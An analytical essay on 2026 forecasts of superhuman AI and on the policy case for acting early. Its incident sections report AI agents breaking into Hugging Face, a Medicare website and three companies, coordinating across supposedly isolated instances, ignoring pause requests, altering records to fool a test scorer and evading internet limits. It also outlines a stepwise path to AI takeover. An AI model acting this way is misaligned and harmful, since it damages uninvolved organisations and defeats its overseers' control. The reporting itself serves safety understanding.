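By August 2026 the forecasters had also lost some confidence in time horizons as a guide, which Lifland and colleagues admitted had "huge weaknesses". They came to prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They subtract one from the uplift to get the gain, then project its growth to estimate when it will reach the level they associate with an automated coder. If AI makes programmers twice as fast, the gain is one. If the gain doubles every six months, it will be 16 after two years, and programmers will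 be 17 times as fast as they would be without AI. This method avoids guessing how long a task an automated coder must be able to finish, but it needs a good measurement of uplift, and most measurements come from asking staff.

### The November update

Lifland and colleagues began their November update with a calculation from METR's findings. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times its old rate and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI alone would raise the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times the old rate. By that estimate, the speed-up came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

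They then used six methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. One uses "research taste", which is skill at choosing experiments and interpreting the results.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reported productivity gains exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
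| Extend the growing gain in research speed from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming software alone can sustain an explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of these methods leave out further speed-up from automation, which should make their forecasts too slow. The second method's forecast is probably too fast because it relies on staff reports of their own productivity. The February date is the most fragile because it comes from a small, unusual subset of the model's runs. When the forecasters also required those runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later. They could not say with confidence why their model had been wrong, and they published quickly, warning that there might be errors.

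Six methods give similar dates, but nearly all of them use information from Anthropic, so they could all be wrong if the company measured its progress badly or if its recent spurt does not last. The methods are therefore more useful as a check on the forecasters' arithmetic than as six separate pieces of evidence.

### Christiano's one in three

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that made ChatGPT possible. He later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel released on 16 November, he said there was "maybe a 1/3 chance that we have superintelligence within one year" if development does not slow (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

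Christiano defined superintelligence as AI systems "much better than humans at almost everything", which people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. Patel summarised this as AI powerful enough to overthrow the government. The definition is close to Bostrom's and more demanding than that of top-expert-dominating AI, which has to be better than top human experts but not necessarily by much. Christiano's one-in-three forecast is therefore bolder than the bottom of Lifland and colleagues' 35–65% range, even though the numbers are nearly the same.

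METR's report and the performance of AI in mathematics and computer science changed his mind that autumn. According to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026), he said that the newest models had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, enough to make a whole decade very productive. He thinks the same could happen in AI research.

Mathematics may be a poor guide, however, because a computer can check a formal proof and a mathematician needs no data centre to test an idea. Christiano concedes that AI research is messier and more limited by a shortage of computing power, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He replies that AI companies are putting far more money and attention into automating their own research than anyone ever put into automating mathematics. That could overcome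 the messiness, but it does less to relieve the shortage, since the companies are already buying computing power as fast as they can.

Christiano also says his most obvious past mistake was expecting progress to be slower than it was. Someone whose forecasts have repeatedly been too slow should move their dates earlier, though it is easy to overcorrect after a surprising month. In the lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he spoke for himself, not for the OpenAI Foundation.

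### Forecasters who moved less

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters have overreacted. On 18 November he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He worries that people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of one possibility. But he would be surprised if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows down. His forecast differs from that of Lifland and colleagues by about a year, which matters a good deal for a law that takes two years to pass, though it hardly affects whether the subject is urgent.

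He moved his forecast less partly because he had already moved it earlier. METR's findings did not surprise him, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been making similar claims about themselves for months. It is fair to criticize people for updating later if they had ignored the companies entirely, but less fair if they had discounted the claims because companies have an interest in making them, and then changed their minds when outsiders looked at the data.

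In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought moved strongly towards expecting AI to automate AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards. Others had treated these as a single conclusion. An overall speed-up of about two times rules out the view that a chip shortage was already stopping extra research effort from having much effect. It doesn't rule out a shortage that becomes serious later, which Davidson had always found the most plausible version. On 18 November he added that his conclusions depended on taking the report at face value.

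Alexander gives later dates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, written before METR's report. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25% chance of it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives even odds that AI clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields would follow within four years. Adding the two medians gives a rough estimate of about 2038 for this smarter AI, just beyond the loose business timescale.

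Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, also gave later dates than the November forecasts. In August he thought AI might fully automate AI research by 2030 or 2031 and reach superintelligence by 2032 or 2033, according to the summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026). But Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of a research organisation called Resolution, gave a short forecast before METR did. In June he expected that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, according to Tom Reed's summary of an interview (2026).

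### How the scenario has scored

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review from that autumn, found that everything the scenario had predicted for August had essentially happened by the end of September. It also noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

The authors graded their own forecast more harshly. In early 2026 they judged that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. In August they put it at roughly 70 to 90%. The scenario reaches superintelligence about 32 months after its publication. At a constant 65% of that pace, it would take 49 months, until about May 2029, and at 75% it would take until late 2028. Even the lowest estimate implies a delay of about 17 months, much shorter than readers of newspaper headlines might have imagined.

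The 65% average made the forecast look better than it was. Benchmark scores, revenue and data-centre construction had kept up fairly well, but the gain from using AI in AI research was only about 17% of the predicted amount. The predicted progress from AI coder to superintelligence depends on that gain, so a scenario could be right about everything else and still be wrong about an intelligence explosion.

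Gary Marcus called *AI 2027* a work of fiction and complained that some of its conclusions were science fiction. This is literally correct but proves little, because the scenario includes dates and numbers that can be checked, and the numbers have been fairly accurate. His criticism has more force against the parts that can't be checked. The scenario's most frightening events depend on a future AI secretly having goals its makers don't share, and no benchmark can show whether that will happen.

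Kokotajlo's supporters often cite *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he published in 2021. It anticipated much of the next few years, although it predicted American chip controls about two years later than they began and AI first beating people at the board game Diplomacy about three years later than it did. The surge of AI propaganda that it predicted had not appeared by April 2025. That is an impressive record for something written before ChatGPT. However, it is only one forecast, and it became famous because it succeeded. One of Kokotajlo's co-authors wrote Astral Codex Ten's favourable review of it.

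Critics have objected to the 2025 model's mathematics. In one version, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. If the first takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it starts at one minute or 16 hours. A physicist who blogs as titotal raised this problem in June 2025 in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

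On this curve, an AI that starts with 16-hour tasks needs 12 months to reach tasks that take a working month, and one that starts with one-minute tasks needs 30. The second AI starts with tasks almost a thousand times shorter but arrives only a year and a half later. With steady four-month doublings, it would arrive more than three years later. A forecaster who assumes such a curve has therefore settled much of the answer before looking at what AI can do today. Lifland and colleagues accept that people strongly disagree about how much the trend will accelerate and that this disagreement can produce vastly different dates, which is one reason they looked for other methods.

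Naam makes a different kind of criticism, based on real work at OpenAI and Google. He used little or no data from Anthropic, the only company METR examined, because Anthropic had not published any as detailed. Naam and METR could both be right if Anthropic's agents are better, or if AI can speed up research while still failing at many of the tasks people give it.

### Responding to evidence, or a fragile method?

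Forecasters who use evidence well can still move their dates in both directions. They shouldn't be able to predict which way their next revision will go, because if they could, they should have made it already. Dates that moved later every year, as dates for some technologies do, would be more suspicious than dates that moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026.

Forecasters also deserve credit for saying what they got wrong. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which came before METR's report, reports one such error. Its author had expected AI's time horizon on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. It now seemed to be about 20 times as long, so he moved his forecasts earlier. Readers can check this explanation, and can object to it if they think easy-to-check tasks are a poor guide to other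 tasks.

The *AI 2027* revisions are less reassuring because the dates moved both later and earlier in response to the same quantity, the speed-up from AI. In December 2025 the forecasters moved the dates later because they expected less speed-up before AI could do all the coding. The following November they moved them earlier after METR found a larger speed-up than they had expected. Either AI's contribution grew very fast in between or at least one of the measurements was badly off, and it is likely some of both.

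At the low end of METR's own range, the speed-up is 1.3 times and 80% of the increase is due to AI, so AI's contribution would be about 1.24 times rather than 1.7. TheZvi reports that Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 times for 2026, so a result of 1.24 would have been no surprise and would have given little reason to change anyone's forecast.

A forecaster who had fully trusted the old model would also have needed very strong evidence to expect the large speed-up. Starting from a 4% chance, they would reach 50% only if METR's result were 24 times as likely with the speed-up as without it. If it were ten times as likely, the chance would rise to only 29%. Lifland and colleagues never relied on the model alone and had other evidence, so their conclusion may still be reasonable. But they must have either distrusted their model considerably or thought METR's estimate very reliable,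 even though most of the evidence METR found most informative is secret.

Some of the instability in the dates is inherent in the subject. As thezvi points out, small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can make dramatic differences to when something happens. Even careful forecasters cannot give steady dates while nobody knows that rate to within a factor of two. The particular year is therefore the least reliable part of these forecasts. Still, every median date in the table of revisions falls before the end of 2036, and these forecasters never doubted the loose business timescale, though others did.

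The events of 2027 will also be weaker evidence than people expect. In *AI #194*, thezvi warns that critics will call the forecasters discredited if the year passes quietly, and argues that they should lose some credibility but not all of it. Suppose someone thinks Christiano's one in three and a sceptic's one in a hundred are equally likely to be the right odds. If a year passes without superintelligence or any deliberate slowdown, that person should still give Christiano's odds a 40% chance of being right.

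### One report, many readers

Within two weeks of METR's report, Cotra, Lifland and colleagues, Davidson and Christiano had all published more alarming views. They had mostly read the same report, so their conclusions were less independent than they appeared. 80,000 Hours notes that some experts who had thought recursive self-improvement was further off changed their minds because of the report.

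The forecasters also read each other's work. Cotra thanks Greenblatt for help with her modelling and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Lifland and colleagues use Davidson's model as one of their six methods. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project and sides with Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an earlier Redwood Research post sceptical of Anthropic's forecast, thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo, Lifland and METR's Megan Kinniment, among others. Discussing drafts with knowledgeable people is good practice, but it makes the published forecasts less independent.

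Whether experts reached their views independently can make a very large difference. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and one good expert's agreement multiplies the odds by five. One expert raises the chance to 36%, and five independent experts would raise it to over 99%. If all five are repeating what they learned from one source, the chance stays at about 36%, and a mistake in that source would mislead all of them.

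The forecasters' judgments are somewhat independent of one another. Each had to work out what METR's findings implied, and could have found errors or disagreed about the consequences, as Davidson and thezvi partly did. Christiano also relied on the mathematical results, which do not depend on Anthropic's internal data. He may know about unreleased models through his position on OpenAI's safety committee, although the reasons he gave in public did not rely on such knowledge.

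Forecasts from before 5 November better show how much these people agreed independently of METR. That summer, Irving thought superintelligence might come by 2028 or 2029, Greenblatt by 2032 or 2033, and Lifland thought even a superhuman AI researcher would take until about 2030. Their forecasts differed by several years, and although nearly all of them expected superintelligence within the loose business timescale, most had spent years in the same small field. A comparable investigation inside OpenAI or Google DeepMind, by people who had not worked on METR's, would test the November forecasts better than further commentary on the data from Anthropic.

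## Incidents and tests that bear on the consequences

Nobody can observe a superintelligence, so evidence about what one would do has to come from much weaker systems. Until 2026, most of that evidence came from laboratory tests. That year, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into the computers of real organisations, which neither company had intended. These cases bear on premise 4, that success would have very large consequences, but they provide little evidence about when superintelligence could be built.

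### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an "autonomous AI agent system" had broken into part of its production systems, but it did not yet know whose agent it was. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services use. The company found no tampering with public models or datasets, but was still checking whether the intruder had seen customers' data.

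OpenAI admitted on 21 July that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well several models, with weaker safeguards than its public products, could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to an internal research model. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to several groups of machines and obtained limited private data. Some also copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) adds that the models got into four accounts on four online services in total.

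OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. METR and Redwood Research studied roughly 1,300 transcripts to find out why. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had worked out how to cheat on the test within four hours, but feared that its automatic scorer would disqualify cheats. Most joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. The scorer made no such check, so breaking into another company did not improve their scores.

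Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, but the damage could have been much worse. Most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed, Forlini reports, and the agents ran every destructive command to a cloud service in a mode that only simulates the result. They may have been acting cautiously or only finding out what they could do.

### Medicare and Anthropic's three cases

A breach in Australia involved no hacking test like the one that partly explains what happened at Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from a government health institute, then broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026),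 which draws on emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament, dates the breach to the early hours of 19 June.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything. The information it took has since become public, and it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). It is more worrying that everyone took so long to react. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of runs, but did not email the agency responsible until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went unread for a day and a half, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived. OpenAI apologised and admitted that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue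 agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

After OpenAI's July disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three break-ins, by Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal prototype, according to *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that each involved unauthorised access to a different organisation's real systems. The models were supposed to attack invented targets, but a "configuration error" had given them internet access, bne IntelliNews reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026). Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

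All three models wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. That makes these cases less alarming than the one at Hugging Face, where some agents noted that the attack was probably unauthorised and continued anyway. Three break-ins in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. This rate doesn't measure how often Claude would attack a real organisation given the chance, because most of the runs presumably offered no route to the internet. At that rate, a company that made a million similar runs a day would still see about 21 break-ins daily.

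### The November outages

In November, many people online suspected a far larger attack. WSOC-TV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) lists failures within a week at Microsoft, the US air traffic network, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency. UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026) recounts that social media posts had warned of a global cyberattack on 17 November, the day several of these systems failed.

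There is no public evidence that an AI caused the outages, or that they had a common cause. Microsoft blamed a software bug dating from July, extra traffic and a temporary shortage of server capacity, and found no sign of a cyberattack or AI interference. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026) summarises reporting by The Guardian that the air traffic failure began with a faulty router in Arkansas. An anonymous source told the Associated Press that a cyberattack had breached an unclassified CIA system, but that was a separate event.

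AI may have contributed indirectly to the outages. Specialists told The Guardian that models from Anthropic and OpenAI find flaws in software faster than companies can safely fix them, and hurried fixes cause failures of their own. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) says the outages probably aren't connected, but the weaknesses behind them might be. The outages are not evidence about how AI behaves, but they show how much depends on a few pieces of equipment. US airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights on 13 November alone, most of them presumably because of the air traffic failure.

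### What the companies stopped

OpenAI deactivated the research model behind the Hugging Face attack and locked away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

The next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in training got past limits on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites.

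On 28 September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. By November OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the setback was fairly short.

Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, refers to a temporary halt in AI training. Anthropic's post of 31 August described a narrower pause of several weeks in its higher-risk training environments. In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down.

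The pauses are weak evidence that either company fears losing control of its models, since any company embarrassed by a security breach might stop work for a few weeks. The shelved release is stronger evidence because OpenAI reportedly found a fault in the model's own behaviour. Better isolation can limit what a disobedient model can access, but it would not correct that fault.

### Controlled tests

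Companies learn of incidents by accident and choose which to publish, so rates are easier to estimate from controlled tests, where the number of attempts is known. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. If each came from a different run, about 16% of runs included one, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 23%. Unsanctioned actions aren't necessarily harmful, so this rate measures how often models overstep and can't be compared directly with Anthropic's figure of one in 47,000.

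The Institute also built a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps from first exploration to full control. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. This is broadly in line with METR's estimate that Mythos has a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, although ten attempts are too few for a close comparison. The simulated network had no staff defending it, which would have made the attack easier. Hugging Face did have defenders and the agents still got in, but hundreds of agents worked on that attack for several days.

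A system that can persuade people may not need to break into anything. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This result is superhuman, but in one narrow skill. Talking an engineer into switching off a safeguard would be much harder, because people give to charity more readily than they break their employer's rules, and a donor has little reason to be suspicious.

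In the best biology experiment, however, AI's ability to answer questions about biology evidently did not make it much help in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to producing a virus. Of those who could use AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

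Those percentages correspond to only four people with AI and five without. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, so the result is consistent with AI nearly doubling the success rate. The AI group also did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The trial is good evidence against a large effect from the models it tested, but they date from mid-2025, before most of the growth in METR's time horizons, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

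### Configuration errors with ordinary remedies

Much of what went wrong in 2026 was poor computer security. OpenAI had weakened the safeguards, given isolated agents access to a shared system and set them problems that might have no solution. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed warnings, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes gaps in monitoring and governance.

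OpenAI promised familiar remedies: stricter isolation, less internet access, tighter control of model weights and far more monitoring. Defenders can also use AI. Hugging Face detected the intrusion partly with its own AI tools and analysed more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. It had to use an open model for the analysis because commercial models would not process the attack data.

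The agents were also poor strategists. They got in each other's way, ignored requests to pause and attacked a company over a scoring rule that did not exist.

But a configuration error explains only why an agent could reach a real target, not why an agent asked to research medical spending would break into a government website. For the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI found part of the explanation in training. Attempts to find hidden files and probe the system's limits became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and the training then reinforced them. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the company concluded that alignment, the effort to make AI do what its developers intend, had failed as much as security had.

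METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

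The events of September were an early test of the ordinary remedies. Another agent got past its internet limits 25 days after OpenAI announced its new safeguards. OpenAI disclosed that breach within days, whereas agents had earlier exchanged forbidden messages for more than two months before OpenAI understood what they were doing. Detection seems to have improved much more than prevention, though one case can't establish that, and OpenAI may not have finished installing the safeguards when the breach happened.

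### From break-ins to loss of control

Some people go much further and see the Hugging Face attack as a large step towards AI taking over. The path they describe runs through an AI company. Agents set up a hidden operation on the company's computers, disable whatever might detect it and influence the training of later models. They gain real power as the company, and eventually governments, hand more work to AI. The evidence for each step by December 2026 was very uneven:

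| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Agents take actions that nobody authorised | Observed at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Agents meant to be separate work together | Observed at OpenAI, with about 1,200 agents |
| Agents hide their actions from people | Partial. They altered records to fool an automatic scorer, but rarely seemed to want to deceive people |
| Agents keep operating after people try to remove them | No public report of this |
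| Agents gain control of how a company trains AI | Not observed, though agents gained administrator access to one OpenAI research cluster |
| AI takes power from governments | Not observed |

The upper half of the table would have looked speculative in 2024, and the lower half still depends on reasoning about systems that don't exist. The steps also differ in difficulty, since getting a scorer to accept a false answer is much easier than deceiving a company's staff for a year while they look for signs of deception.

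Some of these failures could disappear as models improve. A more capable agent might have realised that the attack on Hugging Face was pointless, or that OpenAI would not want it. But if an agent understands what its developers want and is rewarded for something else, greater ability also helps it avoid getting caught. The cheating OpenAI observed became more complex as its models improved, which gives some support to this worry.

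No one has reported a case of lasting concealment, but this is only mildly reassuring, since successful concealment would not be reported. Nobody noticed the Medicare breach for weeks, though there is no sign that the agent tried to hide it. The METR and Redwood investigation focused almost entirely on the week from 7 to 13 July, and its agreement with OpenAI excluded the full extent of the security breach.

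A more modest extrapolation is that AI could do serious harm without wanting power. The agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how a test was scored, and much more capable agents could attack a hospital or a payment system for an equally trivial reason. This would cause serious damage only if agents' skill at breaking into computers grows faster than the ability of developers and defenders to stop them. The AI Security Institute's network test shows that skill growing, but there is far less evidence about defence. OpenAI expects open models, which anyone can run without a company's monitoring, to reach comparable abilities soon.

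## The case for policy now and the objections to it

A government that waited for someone to build a superintelligence would know what it was dealing with, but might no longer be able to do much about it. A government that acts earlier may pay for protection it never needs. The usual way to weigh these risks is to act when:

chance of arrival × loss × share of the loss averted > cost of acting

The loss is the damage the government expects if superintelligence arrives and nobody has prepared, averaged over good and bad outcomes. A measure's cost includes side effects, such as delays to useful products. Dividing that cost by the loss averted gives the lowest chance of arrival at which the measure is worth taking. The table below illustrates this with invented costs and shares.

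| Measure | Cost | Share of loss averted | Lowest chance if the loss is $3 trillion | Lowest chance if the loss is $50 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and audits | $1 billion | 1% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Better vaccine production and cyber defence | $20 billion | 5% | 13% | 0.8% |
| One-year pause in training | $1 trillion | 20% | Never worthwhile | 10% |

Three trillion dollars is about a tenth of what the US economy produces in a year. Answers to the more sceptical wording in AI Impacts' 2023 survey implied a chance of just under 10% that machines could do every occupation by 2036. If superintelligence were about as likely, the audits would be worth their cost at either loss. The vaccines and defences would be worth theirs only at the larger loss, and the pause would not be worth its cost at either, though it would come close. People who agree about when superintelligence might arrive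 can therefore disagree about a pause because they expect different losses.

The share of the loss that audits would avert is the least supported number in the calculation. Nobody has measured it, because superintelligence doesn't exist. If audits would avert none of the loss, they wouldn't be justified however likely superintelligence was to arrive.

### How long preparation takes

The rule compares acting now with never acting, but a government can also wait for better evidence and act then. Whether it has time to wait depends on how long preparation takes. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models applied a year later. The Commission could enforce those duties only from August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

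That overstates the delay somewhat, because the original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators worked out most of those rules after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, about three years and eight months before enforcement began.

Suppose a government waits for conclusive evidence before it starts making policy, and then needs five years to put the policy in place. If there is a 20% chance that superintelligence arrives within five years of that evidence, the policy has a 20% chance of being late. The chance could be much higher if the evidence is that AI research has already been automated. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that the pace of progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, if no other bottleneck appeared. They base this on historical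 estimates of the returns to research.

However, if superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving in the five years from December 2026, a law that takes five years will be late in all of those cases, even if work on it begins today. An early start helps in the years that follow. A government that starts now will be ready at the end of 2031, and one that starts two years later will be ready at the end of 2033. If the yearly risk stays constant, the chance that superintelligence arrives between those dates is about 7%.

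Very short forecasts therefore weaken the case for slow legislation. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, a law on the EU's schedule would come too late to affect the first superhuman AI researcher, and a government would have to rely on measures it could take within months.

Governments can pass laws quickly in a crisis. The UK Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in under a week in March 2020, but that law mostly gave new powers to existing police forces, hospitals and officials. No parliament can create trained AI auditors in a week, or a reliable way to measure how fast a company's research is accelerating. METR needed 11 weeks to examine one company that had invited it in. So the lead-time argument is strongest for building expertise and institutions, and weaker for deciding now which restrictions they should eventually impose.

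### Who wants early action, and what they propose

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made the argument to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024. She testified that the leading companies treated AGI as an entirely serious goal, that many people inside them thought they might reach it in 10 or 20 years, and that some thought it could be one to three years away. She asked for transparency rules, research on measuring AI, outside audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical staff in government and clearer liability for harm, none of which would stop companies from building AI systems.

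Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, responds to people who would rather leave the hard problems to future AI advisers. The paper accepts that such advisers could help with many problems, but argues that some decisions will come before the advisers are good enough and that others will be hard to reverse, including who controls the first very powerful systems and what legal status digital minds have.

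The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, describes the choice as an "evidence dilemma". Acting on thin evidence may produce useless or harmful rules, while waiting for strong evidence may leave society exposed. The report makes no policy recommendations, but it describes how agreeing in advance on warning signs, and on what developers must do when they appear, could soften the dilemma.

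The most detailed proposals are those of Chan and colleagues. The paper's 22 authors include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, but also Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. They set out three priorities:

1. **See what is happening inside the companies.** Governments and auditors would receive standard figures on how much research AI does, how quickly algorithms improve and how companies divide spending between people, experiments and automated researchers. Inspectors might work inside the companies, as those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission do at power plants.
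2. **Be able to steer or slow an intelligence explosion.** Options include conditions for continued development, a limit on how much capabilities may rise in a given period, and procedures for halting particular work in data centres. Countries would also develop ways to check that others are keeping to an agreement.
3. **Prepare everyone else.** This covers emergency plans, medical defences against engineered viruses, and legal limits on how governments themselves use AI.

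Chan and colleagues give a good reason not to leave the third priority until last. AI could speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and inject it into each person. Chan and colleagues are less helpful on what to do first, because nearly every proposal is something policymakers "should consider", without a cost or a threshold. A finance ministry therefore could not use the proposals in the rule above.

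Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, proposes outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed with his call for a slower pace. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. That is the easiest of the three steps and the only one a company can take alone. Competitors who agree to slow down may break competition law, so coordination within the industry probably needs a government's permission.

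### Small chances of enormous losses

In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with an enormous reward. You think he is almost certainly lying, but however small you think the chance is that he's telling the truth, he can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. The same argument would justify acting on any invented reward or catastrophe, so something must be wrong with it.

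In *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act* (2025), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier objects to AI laws on similar grounds. He wants Congress to block state laws that treat "the smallest possibility of existential disaster" as a reason for extreme precaution. He argues that developers find and fix flaws by experimenting, so laws that delay new models may make AI less safe.

His objection defeats some arguments for a pause. If the loss is human extinction, and we count everyone who might have lived in the future, then almost any measure passes the test at almost any probability. The opposite policy also passes, because rushing to build a superintelligence might prevent extinction from some other cause. A government should be suspicious of any calculation whose result depends entirely on the size of the loss.

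It weakens the case for audits much less. The smaller loss in the table above, $3 trillion, is well below the International Monetary Fund's estimates of what COVID-19 cost the world, which exceed $12 trillion. The chances are also not tiny by the standards of other dangerous industries. US nuclear regulators aim to keep the risk of serious core damage below one in 10,000 per reactor each year, which comes to a little under 1% a year across the country's 94 reactors. Few people call that goal extreme, although reactor accidents, unlike superintelligence, have a known history.

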